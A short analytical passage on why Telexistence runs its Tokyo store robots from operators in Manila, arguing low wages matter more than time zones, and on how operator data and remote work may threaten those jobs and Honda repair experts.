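Low wages explain Telexistence's choice of Manila better than Ishiguro's time-zone argument does. Manila is only one hour behind Tokyo, so someone there has to stay up all night to watch the robots in Tokyo at night. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2019) had described a scenario in which Telexistence's robots would staff convenience stores around the clock, with operators in several time zones.

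The jobs may not last either. Telexistence has collected extensive data from its operators' work and is providing it to a San Francisco start-up that builds fully autonomous robots, according to Slashdot. Ishiguro expects machines to gradually take over simple work, which would include picking up a fallen can, while people and humanoids share the work that needs judgement.

Honda's experts would be harder to replace because repairing pumps involves more varied problems than picking up fallen cans. They could still face foreign competition, since a lower-paid specialist in Manila could operate the robot as remotely as one working from home in Tokyo.
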